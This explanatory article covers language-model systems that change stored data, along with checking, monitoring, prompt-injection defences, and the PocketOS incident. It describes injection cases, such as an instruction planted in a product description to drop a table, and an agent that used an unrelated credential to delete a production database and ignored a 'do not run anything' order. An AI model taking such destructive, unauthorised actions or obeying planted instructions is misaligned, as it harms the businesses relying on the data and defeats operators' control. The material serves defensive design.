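# Language models that write data: checking, monitoring and accepting the remaining risk

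## What it means for a language model to change data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people know LLMs from chatbots, but businesses now also use them to change stored data, such as by updating a customer's address, revising a contract or deleting old orders. The data changes only when other software acts on the text the model produces. Red Hat, a software company, therefore distinguishes the LLM from the "LLM system", the larger software that contains it along with parts that involve no AI. An *LLM component* is the part of such a system in which a model produces text, code or commands that the rest of the system uses. A *write* is any creation, change or deletion of stored data.

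### From text to stored data

The most limited way for a language model to change data is to fill in a field. For example, software sends the model an email and prompts it for a delivery date, then ordinary code writes the model's answer to the delivery-date column. The programmer has already chosen which column can change, so the model controls only the value.

A model has more freedom when it rewrites documents. It returns either a whole new version of a file or an edit, which consists of some text and an indication of where it goes. Even if the text is exactly right, the write can be wrong because the text goes in the wrong place. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 edits over 224 files of program code to isolate the step where software applies an edit. When the edits gave their position by line number and the file had shifted by a single line, they silently corrupted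 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the passage to replace instead failed without corrupting the file.

A model can also write SQL, the command language of relational databases, which keep data in tables. One SQL statement can change a single row or every row in a table, and leaving out one condition can turn the first kind of change into the second. People used to reach these databases mostly through applications that checked their input. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes a shift to LLM-driven programs that send statements straight to the database, often knowing only its schema (the description of its tables and columns), and run code that is frequently discarded after one task. These statements bypass any check that existed only in the old application.

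Tool calling gives a model the widest range of ways to change data. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as "send email" or "update order". The model's output names one of them and supplies the details, and the surrounding software runs it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, describes an agent in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as calling the model repeatedly and feeding the results of earlier steps into later ones. It can be hard to tell from a tool call what it will end up writing. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single web request that triggers code on a server, which launches background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database.

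### An assistant for supplier records

A company that buys from many suppliers might keep one table of their names, contacts, payment terms and bank details. That table is its *system of record* for suppliers, the store that an organisation treats as the authoritative version of its data. When a supplier emails about a change, an LLM-based assistant reads the email, finds the supplier and updates the record. The payment software takes its account numbers from the same table.

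Microsoft sells something close to the imaginary company's assistant. Its *Review and apply purchase order changes received in vendor emails* documents an agent, still in preview, that reads suppliers' emails and proposes changes to purchase orders. The changes can involve quantity, unit of measure, price, confirmation, delivery date and cancellation. A purchaser sees the original email, the current values and the proposed ones, then applies the changes one by one or all together with a single button. According to Microsoft, the New Zealand farmers' cooperative Farmlands uses the agent to automate half of its purchase-order email, with staff approving the changes. Bank details are not among the listed fields, but the imaginary assistant can change them, and the company decides whether a person checks first.

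### Why a bad write is worse than a bad answer

If the assistant only answered questions, a wrong account number would appear only in its reply, where the employee who asked might notice it or ask again. When the assistant writes that number to the supplier table, the error stays there after the conversation ends and looks just like the numbers people typed in. The payment software copies it overnight, and a reporting system may too. On Friday, someone uses it to pay an invoice. The next month, the assistant may look up the supplier and read its own mistake as input.

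Ang and colleagues contrast an agent that estimates last quarter's revenue, which leaves the books unchanged, with one that reconciles the accounts and files the tax return. The second agent has modified accounting records and submitted legally binding documents, so its errors can bring penalties or lawsuits. They add that the benefits of automation build up slowly over many successes, while the harm comes abruptly, and that a failure in a system of record can spread before anyone detects it. They argue this rather than measure it, and the argument fits some writes far better than others. A wrong fax number in the supplier table, for example, may never hurt anyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws much the same line in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers only agents that can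 make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and leaves out ordinary chatbots.

### Verification, validation and monitoring

Engineers distinguished *verification* from *validation* long before LLMs. Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation establishes that it serves its intended use. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), a reference work for the profession, quotes an international standard that summarizes verification as "The system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as "The right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*). IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* points out that a system can pass every formal check and still fail its users if the requirements missed what they needed.

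Both words also apply to a single write. To verify a write is to check that it obeys the stated rules; to validate it is to check that it is right for its purpose and true to the facts. (Usage varies, and sometimes flips. The glossary entry NIST's *attribute validation* counts correct formatting as an example of validation, while under NIST's *verification* one sense is confirming that a person really holds the identity they claim, which is a question of fact.)

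Ang and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between verification and validation. A tax agent reads credit card receipts and fills in a table of business expenses, with columns for an identifier, the item, its cost and the deduction. Suppose the agent adds a row for a Porsche that nobody bought. The row has a unique identifier, a plausible cost and a deduction within the legal limit, so it passes verification, but it fails validation because the purchase never happened.

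An *integrity constraint* is a rule about valid data that the database itself enforces. The usual constraints would allow the Porsche expense because they govern what a row contains, not how it came about. Ang and colleagues propose a further rule that every expense must derive from an existing receipt, which would make the Porsche fail verification as well. A designer can turn some questions of truth into rules like this if the code can access a trustworthy source. For the supplier's bank account, code can confirm that the number has the right length and valid check digits. But it can't use the company's own tables to confirm who owns the account, because the email claims that those tables are out of date, so somebody has to ring the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

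Where a rule does exist, ordinary code can test whether an operation follows it. Such a *deterministic check* always gives the same answer for the same input, and persuasive wording cannot change that answer. The alternative is to ask a model whether an operation looks safe. Ang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, supplying a database query, a trivial rule (an average quantity below 30, for instance) and the first 100 rows of the result. Over 13 queries, the models scored only 0.4 on F1, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. This was a small test and newer models may well do better, but persuasive wording could still change a model's answer.

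Deterministic checks make mistakes too. Althoubi built one for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, and ran it on 9,930 of them. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the test of command options, which depends on how much the tools' help texts cover. A command can also be valid and still delete the wrong folder.

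*Monitoring* means observing the system in operation to detect bad writes and attacks. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, for any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. They argue that tests before release are not enough, because these mostly take place in controlled settings and because a model may behave differently when it gets the same input twice. Two of their six categories apply directly to writes: functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and security (whether it can withstand attack and misuse). For the supplier assistant, monitoring could be an alert that goes off when several suppliers' bank details change in one morning, though the changes will already have been made. OWASP lists logging and monitoring among the measures that limit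 damage but don't prevent it.

### Three sources of bad writes

A wrong account number can get into the supplier table through ordinary error, which nobody intends or gains from. The model might swap two digits, or update a supplier's Danish branch when the German branch wrote in.

Doing more than the instruction asked is a different fault. For example, the assistant is asked to correct a phone number and also deletes a second bank account that looks like a duplicate. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, call unintended changes to a system's state "process corruption". In their example, an agent updates the status of users, who should move from "Created" to "Verified" only after they have confirmed an email address. The agent may make a status change that its instructions forbid. Such a write can be bad even if it contains no factual error, because nobody authorised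 it.

Outsiders can also influence what a model writes. *Manipulability* means that text a model reads can change what it does, against its operator's wishes. *Prompt injection* is manipulation through instructions placed in content the model processes; NIST calls one form of it, aimed at agents, "agent hijacking". Summers and colleagues imagine a merchant who hides an order to drop the users table in the description of a matcha tea. An agent assigned to summarise products reads the description and deletes the table. No known method completely prevents prompt injection, because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. A thief writing to the supplier mailbox can lie ("our bank details have changed"), which might fool a clerk as easily, or can tell the model to treat the request as already approved. Only the second is prompt injection, though both can leave the same row in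 the table.

The sources are worth distinguishing even when they produce the same row, mainly because evidence about one is little help in assessing another. A company can sample the assistant's writes and estimate how often it swaps digits. That estimate is nearly useless for judging the risk from an attacker, who can keep looking for one message that works and then send it again. NIST likewise separates attacks through hostile data from the harm that an uncompromised model may do without an attacker.

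Some protections work regardless of the cause. OWASP's term "excessive agency" covers damaging actions that follow from a model's faulty output, whatever made it faulty, and the remedy is to remove functions, permissions and autonomy that the task doesn't need. If the assistant's database account has no permission to change bank details, the assistant will not change them by mistake or for a thief. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third.

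### The path of one write

An email about a new bank account passes through seven stages.

1. Input. The email arrives in the supplier's name. Anyone can send one, so the system has no grounds to trust it.
2. Model. Software combines the email with the operator's instructions and the current record, and passes the whole text to the model.
3. Proposed change. The model returns a supplier, a field and a new value. The table is still as it was. Red Hat advises treating model output as untrusted at this point, until something has checked it.
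4. Check. Verification and validation both belong here. Code tests whether the supplier exists, whether the number is well formed and whether the assistant may touch that field; then a person rings the supplier.
5. Commit. A *commit* is the moment at which a write takes effect in the live data. Integrity constraints act here, and *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* describes the database as the last point at which a deterministic check can stop a rule-breaking write.
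6. Log. The system records the old value, the new one, the time and the email behind the change. Monitoring draws on these entries.
7. Recovery. If nobody has used the new number, an employee can restore the old one from the log. If a payment has gone out, restoring the field leaves the money where it is. The company then needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can simply reverse, such as asking the bank to recall the payment.

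Recovery may be the least settled of these stages. In January 2026, NIST asked how far anyone had got in practice with undoing or rolling back agents' unwanted actions.

The middle of the path has stronger evidence behind it. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a pipeline that loads scientific tables into a database using this division of labour, in which models only propose, code verifies and executes, and people decide what reaches the database. In 20 runs on public biomedical data, the pipeline caught every faulty first proposal and repaired all but one, which a reviewer fixed by hand. It also reconciled 45.1 million values with the database and quarantined or recorded each of nine errors that the researchers had planted. These results are encouraging for a small trial in a single field. However, reconciliation checks only that values arrived intact, so the original tables could still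 have been wrong. A planted data error is also an easier test than an email written to deceive.

Some bad writes will get past every stage. For example, the employee who should call the supplier may be in a hurry and use the phone number in the email. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, and *risk tolerance* is how much of it an organisation has decided to accept for a given purpose. Even within one record, the company might let the assistant change a contact name unattended and accept occasional mistakes, but refuse any new bank account that nobody has confirmed by phone.

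## Why the model must be assumed manipulable: the UK NCSC's argument

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that prompt injection may never have the kind of cure that exists for SQL injection, a similar, older attack, so designers should plan for a model that outsiders can steer. Many security professionals instead expect the same kind of remedy to work for both attacks.

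### Why SQL injection has a cure

Suppose a company's website has a box for looking up a supplier by name. A carelessly written application inserts whatever the visitor types into an SQL command and sends it all to the database as a single piece of text, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, which may let an attacker read or change everything in the database.

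Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The application sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The command is fixed before the name is filled in, so the database can only treat the name as a value to search for. This works whatever the visitor types, so the application doesn't have to recognise hostile input. SQL injection is now rare, but the protection spread slowly. According to David C, the attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves.

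Parameterised queries are still worth using around a language model. When the supplier assistant extracts an account number from an email, ordinary code should pass that number to the database as a parameter, so that the database can't run it as a command. But this doesn't establish whether the number is right or who wanted it there. And if the model writes the whole SQL statement, there is no separate command for parameters to protect.

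### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software joins the operator's instructions and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens. The model repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the sequence. Nothing in this process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. If a candidate's CV contains an instruction to approve it, the model may follow that instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the system.

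Developers try to supply the missing distinction by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, running detectors over incoming text, and labeling outside content as data. Microsoft found that marking the data sections makes injection harder. But a label is only more text in the same sequence, so it changes the odds of the next token without ruling any token out. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a message without limit. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

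He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, which is more cautious than the usual summary of his conclusion. He bases this judgement on how current models work, and it doesn't prove that all future models will have the same weakness. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reasons the same way and describes an instruction to a model as closer to a suggestion than a command.

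### The confused deputy

David C proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. "Confused deputy" is an established term for a program that has more rights than its user and is tricked into using them for an attacker.

For example, a reporting program on a company's server may have permission to write to every folder because it saves reports for every department. If an employee with no access to payroll asks it to save a report under the name of the payroll file, the program overwrites that file without checking whose request it is carrying out.

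The programmer can fix this classical version by making the program check, before it writes, whether the person asking has permission to write to that file. The check works because each request has an identifiable sender.

A tool call from a language model has no such sender. When the supplier assistant produces "update bank account", both the operator's instructions and the email have influenced the output, and the call doesn't record how much each contributed. The surrounding software receives only a request from the assistant, which has permission to make it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". Designers can make the confusion rarer and limit the damage, but he doesn't expect them to eliminate it. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

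### Designing for a manipulated model

If a model can call tools, David C assumes that prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. A designer can apply this rule without estimating how likely an attack is. The company lists everything the supplier assistant can do and imagines a stranger with the same abilities. If the assistant can read any supplier's record, change any field and send email, the stranger can collect every supplier's prices and redirect every payment. This exercise will often overstate the danger, since the attacker still has to get the model to comply. It is useful mainly because it shows which safeguards still work after the model has complied.

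David C wants designers to put more of their effort into safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. One such safeguard is withholding the database permission for bank details, as suggested earlier. Another is code that rejects any batch of changes affecting more than one supplier. Instructions telling the model to be careful are not safeguards of this kind.

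David C also adopts the rule that when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A system that reads email from random outsiders should have only the tools that the company would give to such outsiders. The rule comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer whose 2022 post David C links for the term "prompt injection". NCC Group similarly recommends that the functions available to a model change with the data it receives.

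### The privilege rule at the supplier mailbox

The supplier assistant might have all the rights of the purchasing department before it opens any email. Once an outside email enters its prompt, the rule cuts those rights to what the sender could do alone. Anyone can write to the company and ask it to change a bank account, but the company wouldn't let them log in and make the change, or look up what a competitor charges. So the assistant may turn the email into a proposed change and queue it for an employee, but it may not commit the change.

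The rule covers reading as well as writing. In the path described earlier, software put the supplier's current record into the prompt next to the email. The sender may be an impostor with no right to see that record. Including it does little harm if the model's output goes only to an employee, but an assistant that also answers email could send the supplier's existing bank details to the impostor. It would be safer to leave the record out of the prompt and have ordinary code display it beside the proposal afterwards.

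Some suppliers can have more rights than a stranger. If a supplier has logged in to a portal where the company lets it edit its own phone number, the assistant can make the same edit when it reads that supplier's message, but it can't change another supplier's record.

The rule needs interpretation when a prompt mixes text from several people, as real prompts often do. An employee might forward a supplier's email with the comment "please deal with this". On the cautious reading, the assistant gets the rights of the least trusted writer, since otherwise an attacker would only have to persuade an employee to forward an email. The rule is even harder to apply to stored text. Suppose the assistant copies a sentence from an email into the remarks field of the supplier table, and a month later a manager asks it to tidy the table. The manager seems to be the only person giving instructions, but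 the remarks still come from outside, and the assistant now reads them with a manager's rights. To apply the rule properly, the system would have to record who wrote each piece of text, including text in its own tables.

All this has a price, because an assistant that can only propose changes saves less work than one that makes them. Nor does the rule stop lies. A false request can still reach the queue, and an employee can still approve it. What the rule does is hold the attacker to roughly what they could have tried by writing to a clerk. (The later section on CaMeL and the agent design patterns covers architectures that build such limits into code.)

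### What the German and French agencies add

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, had already given similar advice in their joint guidance, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026). ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* lists it as first published on 11 August 2025. Zero trust is an approach to network security that keeps checking who each user or machine is and what it may do, rather than trusting anything already inside the network, as older networks often did.

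Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a catalogue entry on the document, lists its six principles:

- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing, which means running software in an isolated environment
- monitoring, reporting and controlling
- threat intelligence
- awareness

Unlike the NCSC's argument, the ANSSI and BSI principles address attacks on privacy and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a system learns from. ANSSI and BSI recommend human supervision of critical decisions, while David C concentrates on safeguards in code. In the talk *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, Kühn (2025), a BSI official, summarised the advice as a warning against blind trust in LLM output and against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

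But authentication alone would not protect the supplier table. A manipulated assistant still logs in with its own valid credentials, so a check that the request came from the assistant will pass. The privilege rule adds that the authorisation step must take into account whose text the assistant was reading, so the two documents work better together than separately.

The agencies agree that some risk will remain. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) quotes the principles' warning that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation follows all of them. This was already the German position: BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than three separate experiments would, because the agencies are mostly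 reasoning about the same feature of the technology.

### The case that training is solving the problem

One could accept everything David C says about tokens and still think his conclusion is too strong. A company cares about what the model does, not what happens inside it. If training produces a model that ignores planted instructions almost every time, then the model does distinguish instructions from data in practice, and a designer who assumes an attacker controls it gives up a lot of useful automation for very little safety.

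The figures that developers published in 2026 support this objection better than anything available when the agencies first wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attempts the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Attacks therefore succeeded about one eighteenth as often, 0.21% of the time instead of 3.77%. The 96.23% figure matches the one that TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. When users themselves tried to override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker, and says it dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

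Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

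Safeguards around the model account for some of the progress. VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.8 in a browser with reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. Filters therefore seem useful even though they can't be perfect.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the developers publish them about their own products. The models also differ a lot. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against Opus 5 2.0% of the time. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, which they aren't, a true rate of about 2% would produce no successes in 129 trials roughly one time in fourteen. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI's percentages describe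 its test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

### An attacker can try again

The larger problem is that most of these rates are averages, and attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.2%, this is 3% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 63% after 500.

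Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports rates after 1 and 200 attempts on a system that operates a graphical interface. The table compares the measured rates with the formula's predictions, which are based on the first-attempt rate. The rows come from different tests, so they shouldn't be used to rank the models.

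| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% | Schneier on Security |

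The attack success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts, probably because attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others. For Opus 5, it still rises tenfold between the first attempt and the fifteenth. Against Opus 4.6 with its safeguards on, attacks had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. The setting also matters a great deal. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even with its safeguards off. A company therefore learns little from a developer's best figure unless the test resembles its own system.

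OpenAI also uses the stricter measure when it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give help it should refuse. A model succeeds only if it withstands every attack within a fixed number of attempts. The 99.79% for indirect injection, by contrast, is an average over queries. A model could reach that average by failing very rarely everywhere or by failing reliably in a few situations, which an attacker would look for.

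Test results also depend on the attacker. Published defences against prompt injection have failed when attackers adapted to them. An adaptive attacker had a 1% success rate against Opus 4.5, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described even that as a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

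If the 2.0% figure applied to the supplier mailbox, a thief who sent 15 emails to each of 50 companies with such an assistant could expect to succeed at about one of them. Most thieves are probably less skilled than the benchmark's attackers, and repeated failures may give them away (a later section covers the NCSC's advice on logging). But emails cost almost nothing, and a single redirected invoice could pay for all of them. If the assistant has no permission to change bank details, the successful attack only puts a proposed change in an employee's queue.

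Companies employ clerks who can be fooled, but a sensible company limits what one clerk can do alone, for example by requiring a second signature for a new bank account. The privilege rule limits the model in a similar way. Better training makes it less likely that anyone will need the limit, which may justify looser limits on writes that are reversible and would do little harm if wrong, such as a contact name. To justify removing the limit on bank details, a developer would have to show that the attack success rate stays low however often and however cleverly people try, and a test with 15 attempts can't show that.

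## A production database deleted by a coding agent: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent working for the company deleted its production database, the live database those businesses depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool in which a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, writes code and runs commands. The NCSC recommends limits in ordinary code because attackers can steer a model, but such limits would have mattered at PocketOS even though nobody was attacking.

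Most of the evidence comes from two interested parties. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had already contacted lawyers when he published a long account on X the day after the deletion. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, sells hosting to people who use agents. It replied a few days later.

### Nine seconds

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where programmers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, which means some login details weren't what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files.

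To do this, the agent needed an access token, a long secret string that a program presents instead of a password. (It is different from the tokens that a model predicts.) The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every other operation too.

The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the token, a command to delete a volume and the volume's identifier. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. Crane says it took nine seconds.

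Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Going back to the old backup also left firms that had signed up within the last three months without PocketOS accounts, though Stripe was still billing them.

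### Conflicting reports of the date and the loss

Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) places it "over the weekend". Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (ABC News, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Crane's own date is more credible, and the other two reports may have used the date of his post.

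By the time Crane wrote his post, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data. The missing months of data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an AI incident database with a summary marked as AI-generated, gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, but that is how long Crane had been waiting for a clear answer from Railway when he wrote the post.

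Later reports that Railway recovered all of those months of data are probably right, though nobody independent seems to have checked that nothing is missing. Crane announced the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, says that the customer has all its data. Other reports disagree. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the loss as permanent, and Techzine says that PocketOS could not fully recover the data. Both match the situation in Crane's first post, before Crane announced the recovery.

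Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Those 30 minutes came at the end of the two days. Crane says that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply. (The same post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, which is hard to reconcile with the quoted reply.)

Railway also disputes that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab, an engineer on its developer relations team, writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for every customer at another site. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy the team used.

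### Why the written rules did not stop it

Neither Crane nor Railway mentions planted text or an intruder. As far as anyone has reported, the agent's instructions all came from PocketOS and Cursor, and the agent went beyond them. The privilege rule that David C adopts would not have helped, because the people instructing the agent were entitled to delete the database. His other exercise, imagining a stranger with the agent's access, might have helped, because a stranger who could read the same files would also have found the token.

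The agent's written rules included an instruction, in capital letters, never to guess, and a ban on "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them (git is a tool for tracking versions of code). Crane says these rules match Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project.

Read literally, the git rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely, but no software would have enforced it. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

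Cursor also advertised protection outside the prompt. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had these switched on. He describes an earlier failure of Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in December 2025.

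### The "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane published the reply as a confession, and news reports quoted it widely.

The model produced this answer as a likely continuation of a conversation that already contained the rules, a record of the deletion and Crane's question. An apology listing the broken rules was likely whatever led to the deletion. A different model, given the same transcript and asked why it had deleted the database, might well write a similar apology.

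Parts of the confession may still be true. Someone with a log of the agent's actions could check whether it opened Railway's documentation, but the log couldn't confirm that the agent "guessed" anything. The model may have produced the request without taking the difference between staging and production into account. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* rightly advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot.

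A company that accepts the agent's confession as the explanation will probably add another line to the prompt telling the agent to check first. The record of the request suggests other fixes, because it shows which token the agent used and what Railway's servers allowed it to do.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

If the **token's scope** had been limited to domains, Railway's servers would have refused the request to delete the volume. Crane says Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab says that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope because the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

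Both may be partly right. The token restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but not what it can do there. A company's public web domains usually belong to its production environment, so a token restricted to that environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, a login method for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

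**Separate environments** would have stopped the agent one step earlier, when it looked for a token. An agent working on a staging task doesn't need access to a file containing a production credential. If PocketOS had run the agent on a machine without that file, the agent would have had no token to send.

It is still unclear how a staging task led to the deletion of a production volume. The agent wrote in its "confession" that it never checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. Abdelwahab's earlier Railway post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, includes code that identifies a volume by one value for the volume and another for the environment. The agent's request, as Crane published it, gave only the value for the volume. A single identifier may therefore have covered the volume in both environments, but neither side has confirmed this.

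A **confirmation** step would have come between the request and the deletion. Crane complains that Railway never asked anyone to type DELETE. Several people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, replied that this would have been useless because an agent can answer yes to "Are you sure?" One commenter had built APIs that first return a list of what a request would delete, along with a one-time code for going ahead. That might help if the list shows that the data is live, but an agent can send the code back too. Crane proposes a stronger confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. The data's safety then depends on how careful that person is, a problem that a later section discusses using the example of clinical notes.

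**Delayed deletion** would have let the request through and kept the data. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, keeping deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, Railway also required an administrator for destructive changes, asked for a second login factor if the customer had set one up, and emailed administrators about the scheduled deletion. In the support thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirms that the agent's API request took a path without the 48-hour grace period.

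Railway has since given the API the same 48 hours. A delay is much less useful if the agent can cancel it, and here Railway seems to have been strict. In August 2026 its support bot told a customer who wanted a volume gone, in Railway's *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), that even staff could not shorten the wait. (A later section covers rollback methods in general.)

**Independent backups** determine how much data a company loses, though they would not have stopped any step of this incident. A copy made the night before and stored with another provider would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, and PocketOS could have restored it without waiting for Railway. Railway had offsite copies, but Crane didn't know about them and couldn't restore them himself, so they didn't help the rental firms on Saturday.

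### The dispute over blame

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and used an old part of the API. Abdelwahab points out that the API treated the agent like any other program with a valid token, and that customers' deployment scripts rely on this. In his view, people know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help when they notice a mistake, while agents often do neither. He also concedes that the API should have had an undo and that Railway made it too easy to create an overly powerful token.

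Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more, because its faults affect every customer with live data there. He argues that PocketOS followed the industry's recommendations by using a leading model in a popular tool with explicit safety rules. Many Hacker News commenters blamed Crane for leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach and for keeping no recent backup elsewhere, and they noted that he takes hardly any responsibility in his long post. One commenter defended him, arguing that Cursor advertised safeguards and that customers have to trust their suppliers at some point.

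The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody knowingly gave the agent that access, but someone had left the token in the file. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware reported seeing no statement from either company about its part in the deletion.

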